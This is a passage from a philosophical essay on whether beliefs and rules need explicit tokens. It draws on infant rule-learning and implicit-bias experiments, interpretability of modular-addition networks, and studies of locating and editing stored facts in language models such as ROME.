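However, a system can follow a rule with new items without containing a token of the rule. A device could store the first syllable of each sentence, compare it with the third, and switch on a light if they match. It would respond to "wo fe wo" exactly as it does to "ga ti ga". It would need tokens of the syllables to compare them, but nothing in it would mean *the third syllable repeats the first*. An infant might be born with such a comparator, and two minutes of ABA sentences might only make matches less interesting to her. Her preference for the other pattern shows that something in her responds to the relation between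 the syllables, but either a represented rule or the comparator would explain that preference.

Some of Marcus's critics tried to show that a neural network could do the same without rules. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained a network to indicate whether each syllable matched the one before it, then trained it on the infants' sentences, and it generalised to new syllables. Marcus objected that the feedback in the first stage came from a rule about sameness, so they had supplied the kind of rule they wanted to do without. Sirois, Buckingham and Shultz (2000), in *Artificial grammar learning by infants*, instead used an auto-associator, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and treated larger errors in reproducing a sentence as a sign of greater novelty. They reported successful simulations and argued that the infants' responses were better explained as perception than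 as the use of algebraic rules.

A simulation shows one way to produce the behaviour, which needn't be the infants' way. But it does show that the behaviour alone doesn't establish that infants represent a rule. Marcus's objection to Seidenberg and Elman doesn't establish this either, because a network that learned to detect sameness in training would be executing a rule about sameness, which doesn't require representing the rule.

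Other experiments varied the materials. Saffran, Pollak and colleagues (2006), in *Dog is a dog is a dog*, found that infants of the same age pick up ABA and ABB patterns in pictures of dogs and cats. Marcus, Keith Fernandes and Scott Johnson reported in 2007 that infants have trouble learning such patterns from musical tones, but do better if they first hear the pattern in speech. This transfer from speech to tones is closer to what we would expect if infants represented the rule. But the infants do the same thing with both materials, so one comparator that takes input from either could explain it.

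A more basic problem is that the original effect may not be reliable. In *Rule learning in infants in the speech and general auditory domains*, Geambaşu, van Renswoude and colleagues set out to extend the 1999 study and then to replicate it closely. In a later replication, published in 2022, Geambaşu and another group of colleagues tested 96 infants in four laboratories using the original recordings. They found no difference in looking time between the two patterns.

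### Being told, and being trained

We learn most about tokens from experiments on liking and disliking. Researchers measure an *implicit evaluation* indirectly, often with the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Participants use two keys to sort words and pictures as fast as they can. If someone is faster when insects share a key with bad words than when insects share a key with good words, researchers infer that she evaluates insects negatively, whatever she says about them.

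Most psychologists have thought that these evaluations come from associations. If someone associates insects with badness, thinking of one brings the other to mind. Toribio (2018) explains in *Implicit Bias* that the linked items don't form anything that could be true or false. An association is therefore much like the wire that takes a machine from P to Q without a token of the conditional.

Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, argued that implicit biases are unconscious beliefs with propositional structure. His test relies on how associations change. We can weaken someone's association between salt and pepper by repeatedly presenting one without the other, and we can counter her association of something with badness by pairing it with good things. Giving her reasons shouldn't change either association. So if reasons or logical relations do change an implicit evaluation,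 he concludes, that evaluation isn't an association.

In one of Mandelbaum's examples, a 2005 study, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues taught participants to dislike an unfamiliar person, then told them that this person disliked a second stranger. If associations add up, the second stranger should seem doubly bad, but on an implicit measure, participants liked him. Mandelbaum considers whether the associative theory could explain this by adding inhibition, so that some links suppress others. That might explain why participants didn't dislike the second stranger, but not why they liked him.

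In another of his examples, Aiden Gregg and colleagues invented two tribes, the Niffites and the Luupites. Some participants went through 240 rounds in which one tribe's name appeared with words like "barbaric" and the other's with words like "benevolent". Others were simply asked to suppose that one tribe was savage and the other peaceful. The two groups had equally strong preferences on the IAT. Participants who were told that a third tribe, the Jebbians, was equivalent to the Niffites evaluated the Jebbians accordingly.

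The comparison between 240 pairings and one supposition is weaker than it looks, because Mandelbaum accepts that people can acquire an association in a single step, as when one bout of sickness puts someone off a food. The pairings may also have reached their full effect long before the 240th. But the evidence that words work better goes beyond one small study. In *Attitude Change via Repeated Evaluative Pairings Versus Evaluative Statements*, a project with 5,317 participants, Kurdi and Banaji (2019) note that statements shift IAT scores more than repeated pairings do, at least when the test comes immediately afterwards.

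Mandelbaum also cites a study in which strong arguments for hiring African American professors improved IAT scores and weak ones didn't, although the professors appeared equally often in both texts. A defender of associations could reply that the strong arguments involved better things, such as smaller classes.

Kurdi and Dunham (2021), in *Sensitivity of implicit evaluations to accurate and erroneous propositional inferences*, largely avoided this problem. Their 3,928 participants read conditionals about unfamiliar people, such as "if you see a blue square, Ibbonif is sincere". Then either a blue square or a grey blob appeared. The name occurred together with "sincere" in both cases, but only the blue square justified concluding that Ibbonif was sincere. Implicit evaluations followed the inference. They also reflected the mistake of some participants who saw the grey blob and wrongly concluded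 that Ibbonif was *not* sincere.

This experiment tests *modus ponens* almost directly, and it fits both clauses of Fodor's claim. A participant has to combine two pieces of information she has only just received, the conditional and the blue square, to form a view of Ibbonif. She can't already have a connection between them, as she might after hundreds of pairings, so the best explanation is that she has tokens of both and some process combines them. The rule of inference may not need a token, since the people who went wrong with the grey blob presumably didn't consult a statement of the fallacy they were committing.

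This is why sensitivity to evidence and inference is a better sign of a token than either inability to report or generalisation to new items. Once a participant hears that the Jebbians are equivalent to the Niffites, her opinion of the Niffites can determine her opinion of the Jebbians, whether she dislikes the Niffites or admires them. She is using her information about the Niffites in a way she was never trained to use it, whereas a comparator for syllables only repeats the same comparison on new syllables.

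### What the implicit measure picks up

The best reply for a defender of associations is to grant that people reason in these experiments. Perhaps participants consciously conclude that the Jebbians are savage, and this conclusion then creates a link between Jebbians and badness, which is all the IAT detects. On this account, participants do token the premises, but the state that affects their key presses may not be one of those tokens.

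To decide between these views, experimenters would need people who consciously think well of a group but evaluate it badly on the IAT. They could then tell these people that a new group is equivalent to the first and see which evaluation carries over. If people consciously thought well of the new group but evaluated it badly on the IAT, that would suggest that the implicit state can itself serve as a premise. In Gregg's experiments and in Kurdi and Dunham's, participants could have drawn all their inferences from a conscious belief.

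Implicit evaluations are less responsive to inference than conscious ones. In *Model-free and model-based learning processes in the updating of explicit and implicit evaluations*, Kurdi, Gershman and Banaji (2019) taught people that one thing leads to a second, which leads to a reward or a loss. They then changed the second thing's outcome, and people had to work out for themselves what this meant for the first. People revised their conscious evaluations accordingly, but their implicit ones stayed the same.

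Kurdi, Kirsten Morehouse and Dunham found a similar difference in degree in a 2023 meta-analysis of 51 reports with 23,255 participants. They examined cases where the relation between two things conflicts with the mere fact that they occur together. For example, a medicine that prevents headaches is good, even though it occurs together with something bad. The relation had more influence than co-occurrence on both kinds of evaluation, but the effect was 0.97 standard deviations for conscious evaluations and only 0.27 for implicit ones. The implicit results also varied a lot between studies.

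Madva (2015), in *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, argues that a state has to be sensitive to words like "not" and "if" to count as a belief, and that implicit attitudes seem not to be. In a 2008 study by Gawronski and colleagues, for instance, practice at rejecting stereotypes made them stronger. Mandelbaum could answer that people often cling to beliefs despite good evidence. He says as much about the participants in Gregg's study whose preferences weakened but didn't reverse when they were asked to suppose that the tribes' characters had been the other way round. That is fair, but it makes his test one-sided, because change in response to reasons counts in favour of belief while failure to change doesn't count against it.

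Neil Levy, in *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, holds that implicit attitudes take part in something like inference, so they can't be mere associations, but he denies that they are beliefs. This view seems to fit the mixed results best. If he is right, some implicit attitudes could be tokens that affect behaviour without having the wide range of uses that Fodor's core cases require.

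More behavioural tests would help, but what they can establish is limited. Suppose a woman hears once that the Niffites are cruel, and afterwards avoids them, warns her friends about them and thinks worse of the Jebbians. By the argument from flexibility, one stored item explains all this better than a separate change in her brain for each response. But an experimenter who controls only what she hears can't change the supposed item on its own and see which responses change with it. Nobody yet knows how to do that to a single belief in a human brain.

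## What counts as a token in a neural network: weights and activations

An experimenter can read every number in an artificial neural network, change one of them, and run the network again on exactly the same input. Nobody can do this with a brain, so it should be easier to find out whether a content acts through a token in a network than in a person. But first we need to know which parts of a network could be tokens. The candidates are the weights, which are set during training and then normally stay fixed, and the activations, which change with the input.

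### One forward pass

A typical network consists of simple units arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each activation it receives from the previous layer by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, and adds a constant called a bias. It then applies a simple function to the total to get its own activation. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The resulting activations feed the next layer, and so on up to the output, in a process called a *forward pass*. Training sets the biases along with the weights, so biases can count as weights here.

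Suppose a single unit forecasts rain. One input is 1 if the sky is dark, the other is 1 if the air pressure is falling, and each is 0 otherwise. Both weights are 1 and the bias is −1. If the sky is dark but the pressure is steady, the total is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the unit stays off. If the pressure is falling too, the total is 1 and the unit forecasts rain. With a bias of 0, it would forecast rain whenever either sign was present.

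The inputs are tokens if we accept that they mean what their designer intended, for example that the sky is dark. But no activation means *if the sky is dark and the pressure is falling, it will rain*. The weights and the bias make the network behave as if it accepted that conditional, much as a wire can make a machine go from P to Q.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use a mechanism called attention, which lets each position in a text draw information from other positions. Engineers often call the strengths of these links "attention weights", but they are activations, because the network computes them afresh for each input.

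### A network that adds on a circle

Networks that do modular addition are among the best understood trained networks. Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. They showed it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too. They then worked out how the network calculated its answers.

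The method is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. So 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.

The network has no protractor, so it represents each angle by its cosine and sine. For 9 these are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are about −0.87 and 0.5. It then combines them in the way that two school identities describe:

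- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. Finally, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from 60 degrees. The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

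With 113 hours on the dial, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The network widens this gap by using five circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. On the 12-hour clock, a second circle might place each hour 150 degrees after the one before. The neighbours 1 and 3 would then score −0.87 on the second circle, for a total of 0 across both circles. The best wrong answers, 4 and 12, would total 1, against 2 for the right one.

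This network has tokens of the operands but not of the rule. When the input is 9 and 5, some activations carry 9, some carry 5, and later ones carry their sum. No activation carries either of the identities or the instruction to add the angles. The weights take the network from the operands to the sum, so it executes the rule without representing it, as Fodor's second clause allows.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. They identified ten directions in the activity of the 512 hidden units, each a weighted sum of the units' activations, with a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles. They measured performance by the network's *loss*, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Removing everything except the ten directions halved the loss. Removing only those directions raised it from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse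 than the loss of about 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between activations and sums, because it shows that the last step of the computation depends on the activations that carry the sum. But it comes from a tiny network with one task, and Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took much manual effort.

They also found something like a change from Lisa, who memorised every sentence of Evans's language, to Wendy, who learned its words. The network got the training pairs right early on, but it failed on new pairs until around the 10,000th pass through the data. Between roughly passes 1,400 and 9,400, its performance on the training pairs hardly changed, but removing the five circles harmed that performance more and more. The network was producing the same answers in a different way, and an observer could not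 have detected this from its answers to those pairs alone. Researchers call such late and sudden success on new cases *grokking*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as the setting in which researchers have most completely shown how to track a mechanism while it forms.

The finished network is also a good candidate for tacit knowledge, because it uses the same points for 9 in every pair that contains 9, and one set of weights for all 12,769 pairs. However, Davies denied that networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge, and *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* argues that connectionist nets can't implement tacit rules. If belief requires being able to use the information for other purposes, the network doesn't believe anything about addition, because it can't use its rule to find the number that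 must be added to 5 to make 2.

### The same sums by another rule

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that very similar networks can add in a different way. The method described above, which the paper calls the Clock, has to multiply activations by one another, and attention makes this possible. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it didn't depend on the input, the network learned a different method, the Pizza.

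The Pizza method adds 9 and 5 by marking both hours on the rim of a clock face and finding the point halfway between them, which lies in the direction of 7 o'clock. The midpoint for 1 and 1 is at 1 o'clock, and every other pair that adds up to 2 on the clock has its midpoint on the line from 1 to 7. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line, or thin slice around a line, contains the midpoint, unless the midpoint is the centre, which is on every line.

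The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 12 and the second to 10. The networks use several circles, which reduces this problem because numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. With only one circle intact, a Pizza network was right 32.8 per cent of the time, and with three it was right 91.4 per cent of the time. As the method predicts, the strength of its correct answers depended on how far apart the two inputs were. When a circle was isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

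The two networks learn the same sums, so they are a real example of Cummins's point that different machines can compute the same function. But researchers disagree somewhat about how different the networks are. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. It resembles finding an hour on a 12-hour clock from its remainders. If the hour leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and also when divided by 4, it must be 2 o'clock. On their account, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of candidates that are close together on that group's circle, and the groups jointly pick out one.

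We could say that a network adds angles or that it narrows down candidates, and both descriptions could be true. If the rule were the content of a belief, we would want to know which of these the network believed. If the network only executes the rule, we don't have to choose, because a process can fit a detailed description and a more abstract one at the same time. This favours Fodor's practice of treating such rules as descriptions of how a system works. It also means that a researcher can discover which rule a network follows without discovering a content inside it.

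### Explicit data, built-in program

In the 1980s, many people thought that networks differed from earlier models of the mind mainly in having no explicit rules. James McClelland and colleagues contrasted the traditional approach, in which processing mechanisms consult a body of rules, with connectionist models, in which the knowledge lies in the connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this view was confused. They wrote that a classical machine must make explicit "not its program but the symbols that it writes on its tapes". An engineer can hard-wire the entire program if the machine never needs to modify or examine it. For example, a classical program that parses sentences must have explicit descriptions of their structure, but it needn't have an explicit grammar.

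Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that evidence of a mental process running without explicit rules doesn't count against classical theories, which allow such processes. But they thought that evidence of a process that consults explicit rules would count against connectionism, because networks lacked the means to encode and apply rules. The claim about connectionism looks doubtful now that language models follow instructions written in their prompts, since a prompt puts the rule itself into the activations. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that such a network has come to implement a classical machine, a possibility they allowed for.

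The addition network has explicit data and a built-in program, as a classical machine may, but its data are not fully classical. *Language of Thought* quotes Tim van Gelder's description of classical theorists as committed to "strictly concatenative" representations, in which the parts of a complex representation are physically present in the whole, like the words in a sentence. This requirement is stronger than the one in Fodor's motto, because a point on a circle can be an explicit token of 9 without containing anything like words.

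### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

It's natural to treat something a network does, such as adding, as its program, but it's harder to treat facts this way. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a small network to classify propositions as true or false. This network, Network A, had 16 input units, a middle layer of four hidden units, and one output unit. They coded each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The training set contained ten truths and six falsehoods, such as "Fish have legs". They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every truth and below 0.1 for every falsehood. It also classified two new propositions correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

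Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A on 16 propositions, including "Dogs have fur". The network has only 68 connections and five biases. They say that many of these take part in every judgement, and that any one helps to encode information about many propositions. They then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but none of the differences could be identified as encoding the extra proposition.

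Ramsey and colleagues thought Network A conflicted with how we ordinarily think about beliefs. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the butler said he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. Network A doesn't allow such distinctions. In their view, it makes no sense to ask whether its representation of a particular proposition helped to produce a given answer.

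Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs. They didn't claim that it does, and they expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the argument as a reason to reject such models. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* objects that a theory can fail to vindicate our everyday beliefs without implying that they are false, just as quantum physics doesn't vindicate tables and chairs but doesn't show that they don't exist either. That is true, but we can say which particles make up a table, and Ramsey and colleagues argued that we can't say which part of the network makes up a belief.

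Fodor's two clauses sharpen Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion because they set different requirements for knowledge and for a program. Ramsey and colleagues quote Paul Smolensky, who says that people usually regard the weights as encoding a network's knowledge, and that in this sense the weights "play the role of the program in a conventional computer". If the weights are only a program, they needn't contain a token of any fact, so it's no surprise that nobody can find one. But if they hold beliefs, each belief needs a token whenever its content affects what the network does.

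So Fodor can answer the question that Ramsey and colleagues thought senseless. The belief that dogs have fur played no part in Network A's answer, because the network has no such belief. It applies a complicated rule for sorting strings into two groups. The input contains a token of the proposition that dogs have fur, but that token only encodes the question. The input for "Fish have legs" contains the same kind of token, and the network rejects that proposition.

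On this account, Network A threatens common sense only if people's beliefs affect their behaviour in the same way, without being tokened. Fodor accepted that this would refute his theory. But people can take in a single fact quickly, which is one reason to doubt that their beliefs work this way. As critics of such models pointed out, we can just tell Henry that his car keys are in the refrigerator, whereas Network A would need retraining. Modern language models can use a fact that appears once in a prompt, but their weights don't change when they do.

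Ramsey and colleagues argued less convincingly that the networks which store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a connectionist theory could describe, a formulation Fodor had suggested. The weights of addition networks look just as disorderly at first glance. Different networks also use different circles, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice to their random starting weights. Yet a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves, reveals the circles in many of these networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also reports such structure in recurrent networks, which process their inputs one after another. So networks with different individual weights can share a mechanism that a theory can describe.

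Ramsey and colleagues admitted that Network A might contain a hidden code that stored each proposition separately, much as a word processor can scatter a sentence across its memory and still delete it without deleting the others. They thought their critics had to show that this was likely. Researchers have since looked for similar separate storage in language models by trying to edit single facts.

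### The reply from the hidden units

Some critics thought Ramsey and colleagues had looked for beliefs in the wrong place. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. We can treat these values as the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point, so perhaps that pattern of activation is the network's belief that dogs have fur.

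This reply has merit. The input string shows only which proposition is in question, whereas the hidden pattern shows whether the network accepts it. The output unit takes only a weighted sum of the four hidden activations, so a flat boundary in the space of those activations must separate the points for all ten truths from the points for the six falsehoods. A pattern on the "true" side could therefore be a token of the judgement that dogs have fur.

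Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs outlast patterns of activation. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a pattern of activation exists only while the network is processing the relevant input, and a network has only one overall pattern at a time. Their critics then suggested that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern, just as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions aren't separate enough, because while the network is responding to one proposition, nothing determines whether its disposition to respond to another is also involved.

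Fodor can accept the point about duration, because he required only a disposition for beliefs that are currently idle. He would also say that a belief plays a part in an inference when its token occurs as a step. On this view, if a network produced a pattern that meant *the train is out of service* as a step toward *the butler is lying*, and never produced one about the hotel, then it relied on the belief about the train. This can't happen in Network A, because it has a single hidden layer and judges one proposition at a time. A network with many layers, or one that runs repeatedly on its own output, has room for intermediate steps, and an experimenter can investigate whether it takes them.

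The hidden patterns in Network A are still not beliefs. Only the output unit uses them, and only to sort them into true and false. The network could not use *dogs have fur* to infer that a dog will leave hairs on the sofa.

### Four ways to read the weights

Suppose a large language model has learned in training that dogs have fur, and this affects what it writes about allergies, carpets and winter walks. There are at least four views about what its weights contain.

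Fodor's remarks about programs suggest that the weights contain only executed rules. On this view, the weights take the model from one set of activations to another, and only the activations have contents. This fits the addition network well. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes a network simple enough for someone to work out on paper the weights that solve the task, so an engineer could build in the rule without any training. The view fits knowledge of facts less well. If a model knows that dogs have fur, we would have to say that it has one rule for questions about allergies, another for questions about carpets, and so on, and the argument from flexibility counts against a long list of separate rules with a common subject. It would be simpler to suppose that the weights produce a token meaning that dogs have fur whenever the model needs one.

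In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) holds that a neural network's weights would encode dispositional (standing) attitudes, which are typically inactive, and that its activations would encode occurrent ones. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he also allows for "generalized" attitudes, in a sense broad enough that a thermostat can represent the temperature and have a goal.

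Fodor could accept most of this, provided that an activation with the right content appears when a standing belief has its effects. The belief's content is "inactive" when the weights aren't currently producing any activation that carries it. The weights themselves may still be in use, since the same weights the model relies on for the fact about dogs may be helping it to write about tax law.

The addition network gives a simple example of a standing state becoming active. Its first set of weights has a separate list of 128 values for each number. When 9 appears in the input, the network copies the list for 9 into its activations. The list is always there, but it affects the sum only when 9 is one of the operands. It isn't a belief, because it stands for a number and not a proposition. Still, it shows that weights can have separable parts with something like contents of their own. Facts may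 not be stored in such an orderly way.

Horgan and Tienson's view is the one that really conflicts with Fodor's. They hold that morphological content, which is stored in a lasting structure, can have effects without ever being tokened. Their best argument concerns relevance, which Fodor came to see as a serious problem for his theory. A person can't bring to mind everything she believes that bears on a piece of news, but she doesn't have to if much of this background shapes her thinking through the structure of her brain.

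Morphological content may be only another name for an executed rule. The addition network's weights embody facts about cosines, in that its answers depend on those facts, but there is little reason to say that the network has an attitude towards them. Horgan and Tienson need a case in which the information that dogs have fur acts as a belief does, even though no activation carries it. Such a case would be hard to find, because researchers would need good grounds for saying that the activation was absent rather than just unrecognised.

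In 1990, William Ramsey and his colleagues said that there was "a clear sense" in which Network A stored information about its 16 propositions, but in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) he argued that weights don't represent anything. He held that calling something a representation has to explain what it does in the system, and that reliably causing suitable behaviour isn't enough. A gun's firing pin connects the pull of the trigger with the shot, but we learn nothing by saying that it represents the trigger. Weights likewise dispose a network to respond in certain ways, and we can describe them fully as causes without saying that they are about dogs.

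If Ramsey is right that weights have no content, they can't be a counterexample to Fodor, because they aren't a case of content having effects without being tokened. But his standard may also exclude many activations. A hidden unit that only responds to some feature of the input may be no more of a representation than the firing pin. If most activations were like this, networks would have no explicit data either, and Fodor's theory would not apply to them. The addition network does better, because Ramsey accepts that something represents when the system uses it as a model whose internal relations match those of the things it stands for. The points on the circles are related to one another as the numbers are, and the network gets the right sum only because of that match.

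More than one of these views can be true of the same network. One model could execute rules of grammar, have standing beliefs about dogs, and contain many weights that aren't about anything. To choose between the views for a particular fact, we need to know whether an activation carries that fact when the fact affects what the network does, and what happens when someone changes the activation but not the weights.

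### Weights as data for the hardware

Someone might object that weights obviously have tokens. They are stored in a file that the processor reads each time it runs the network, and changing a number in that file might change the network's behavior.

The same was true of the chess program on the disk, which was data for the interpreter and not for the chess player. Fodor and Pylyshyn make a similar point with Turing's universal machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine by reading a description of it. The simulated machine's rules are explicit for the universal machine, but the simulated machine may follow them without representing them. Likewise, the processor that runs the addition network reads the network's weights, but no unit in the network does, since each unit receives activations that the weights have already scaled.

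The case for calling weights tokens is even weaker than it was for the chess program. The line on the disk stated the rule about the queen, so it was a token of that rule for the interpreter. A file of weights contains only numbers, so the processor might treat an entry as 0.37, but not as representing anything about angles or dogs.

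## Experiments on stored facts and intermediate steps in language models

A language model can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't mention Seattle, so the model's weights must somehow store the fact. If the fact affects the answer as a belief would, Fodor's first clause implies that some activation carries it while the model computes the answer. Researchers can look for such an activation, change it, and see whether the answer changes. They can also change the weights.

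### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did both with GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. Each layer of a transformer produces a *state*, a long list of activations, for each word of a prompt. Attention brings in information from earlier words, and a *feed-forward module*, a small network of ordinary units, works on one word at a time.

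Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times on the same prompt. They first run it normally and record every state. Then they run it with random noise added to the input for "Space Needle", so the model loses much of the information about its subject and will probably answer incorrectly. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore a single state to its normal value. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, the restored state carries something that matters for the answer.

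Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last word of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. The strong effect at this early position was a new discovery, because at "Needle" the model has not yet read "is in downtown". Strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt were expected, since the model is about to answer there. Feed-forward modules accounted for more of the early effect than attention did.

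The restored state might only identify the building, with later layers supplying the city. To check this, Meng and colleagues froze the feed-forward modules at that word in their noisy condition, so that the modules couldn't respond to a restored state. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring one in a higher layer worked almost as well as before. So the lower states seem to depend on the middle modules to add something that the higher states already contain. A natural interpretation is that the lower states identify the Space Needle and the middle modules add facts about it, including its location.

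If so, an activation does carry the fact, as Fodor's first clause requires. But a one-step question was unlikely to refute the clause, because some late activation must carry Seattle for the model to produce the word, whatever happens earlier.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng and colleagues next tried to change what the model had stored. Their method, *rank-one model editing* or ROME, treats the second set of weights in a feed-forward module as a memory made of keys and values. A key is a pattern of activations that identifies a subject, and the value is the pattern that the weights produce in response. In an example that Budding adapts from their work, the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome in three steps:

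1. Find the key. Run the model on short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower", each starting with different random words, and average the activations that reach the chosen weights at "Tower".
2. Find the new value. Without changing any weights, search for a pattern that would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" if the module produced it. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
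3. Change the weights so that the key produces the new value.

The third step is a short calculation. Write W for the old table of weights, k for the key and v for the new value. The old weights respond to k with Wk, so the edit has to add the difference, v − Wk, whenever k comes in. A simplified version of the formula is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

where k·k multiplies each number in k by itself and adds up the results. If we apply the new weights to k, we get Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, as intended. For another key m, the edit adds the same difference multiplied by (k·m)/(k·k), which measures how much m overlaps with k. If they don't overlap, nothing changes. If the Louvre's key overlaps with the tower's by half, half of the difference gets added to the Louvre's value as well. The full formula reduces this interference by taking account of the keys that typically occur in a sample of Wikipedia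 text.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false facts. After an edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit shouldn't affect, the true answer was more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary further training on the new sentence taught the model the false fact just as reliably, but reduced this figure to 40.4 per cent.

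Editing also affected longer texts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

ROME works through an activation by design. The researchers first find a pattern of activations with the right effects, then adjust the weights to produce it. So a fact in the weights *can* act by producing an activation that carries it, but this doesn't establish that facts the model learned in training act the same way.

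### Editing a layer where the fact isn't

If tracing locates stored facts, edits should work best in the layers it picks out. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Tracing placed many of these facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. Yet edits in layer 6 raised the new answer's probability by an average of 99 per cent of the maximum possible increase, and the average was above 96 per cent in every other layer they tested except the last.

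Tracing was almost useless for predicting which edits would succeed. In layer 6, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts instead of replacing them, and tracing still did very little to help predict success.

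They suggest that because information builds up over many layers, an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. An edit can therefore work even in a layer that didn't store the old fact, so its success is poor evidence that the fact was in the weights that the researchers changed. Some later work doesn't use tracing at all. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to the moral judgements of language models, applies ROME to its software's default layer.

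This doesn't refute the tracing results. Hase and colleagues think tracing answers a different question, namely where the activations carry a fact during processing. That question matters more for Fodor's first clause. Their experiments used two fairly small models and short factual prompts, so the results might differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

### Whether an edit has the consequences of a belief

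Meng and colleagues found that each of their edits changes a fact in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. By contrast, someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would mention it if a friend asked what to see in Rome. A one-way edit resembles the wire that takes a machine from P to Q but doesn't let it reason from not-Q to not-P.

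Editing one stored fact can change some of a model's related answers. Budding reports that after an edit placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model generated text in which people pass the Brandenburg Gate on their way to it. But one good continuation doesn't show that the model's other answers changed consistently. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues used about 5,000 edits to test whether related answers changed too. If an edit gives Johnny Depp a son called Jack, the model should also identify Jack as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The leading editing methods often failed to make such changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

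Stewart Slocum and colleagues reported a similar weakness in 2025. They compared editing a model's weights directly with training it further on many invented documents consistent with a false fact. The direct edits had only shallow effects, whereas after training on documents, the false fact often affected conclusions several steps away and survived challenges. Even with this training, false facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world tended to be fragile.

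These results suggest that ROME's edits are a poor model of what ordinary training stores. They also fit the argument from flexibility. A fact in the prompt has tokens in the activations from the start, so any later part of the processing can use it, whereas a change to one module's response to "Eiffel Tower" affects the processing only when that name comes up.

### Does a successful edit reveal tacit knowledge?

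Budding treats the results of Meng and colleagues as preliminary evidence that language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. She proposes the stored key-value pair as the causal common factor. A single edit to that pair changes the model's answers to many wordings of a question about the Eiffel Tower and leaves its answers about other landmarks mostly unchanged, as we would expect if one mechanism handled all the wordings.

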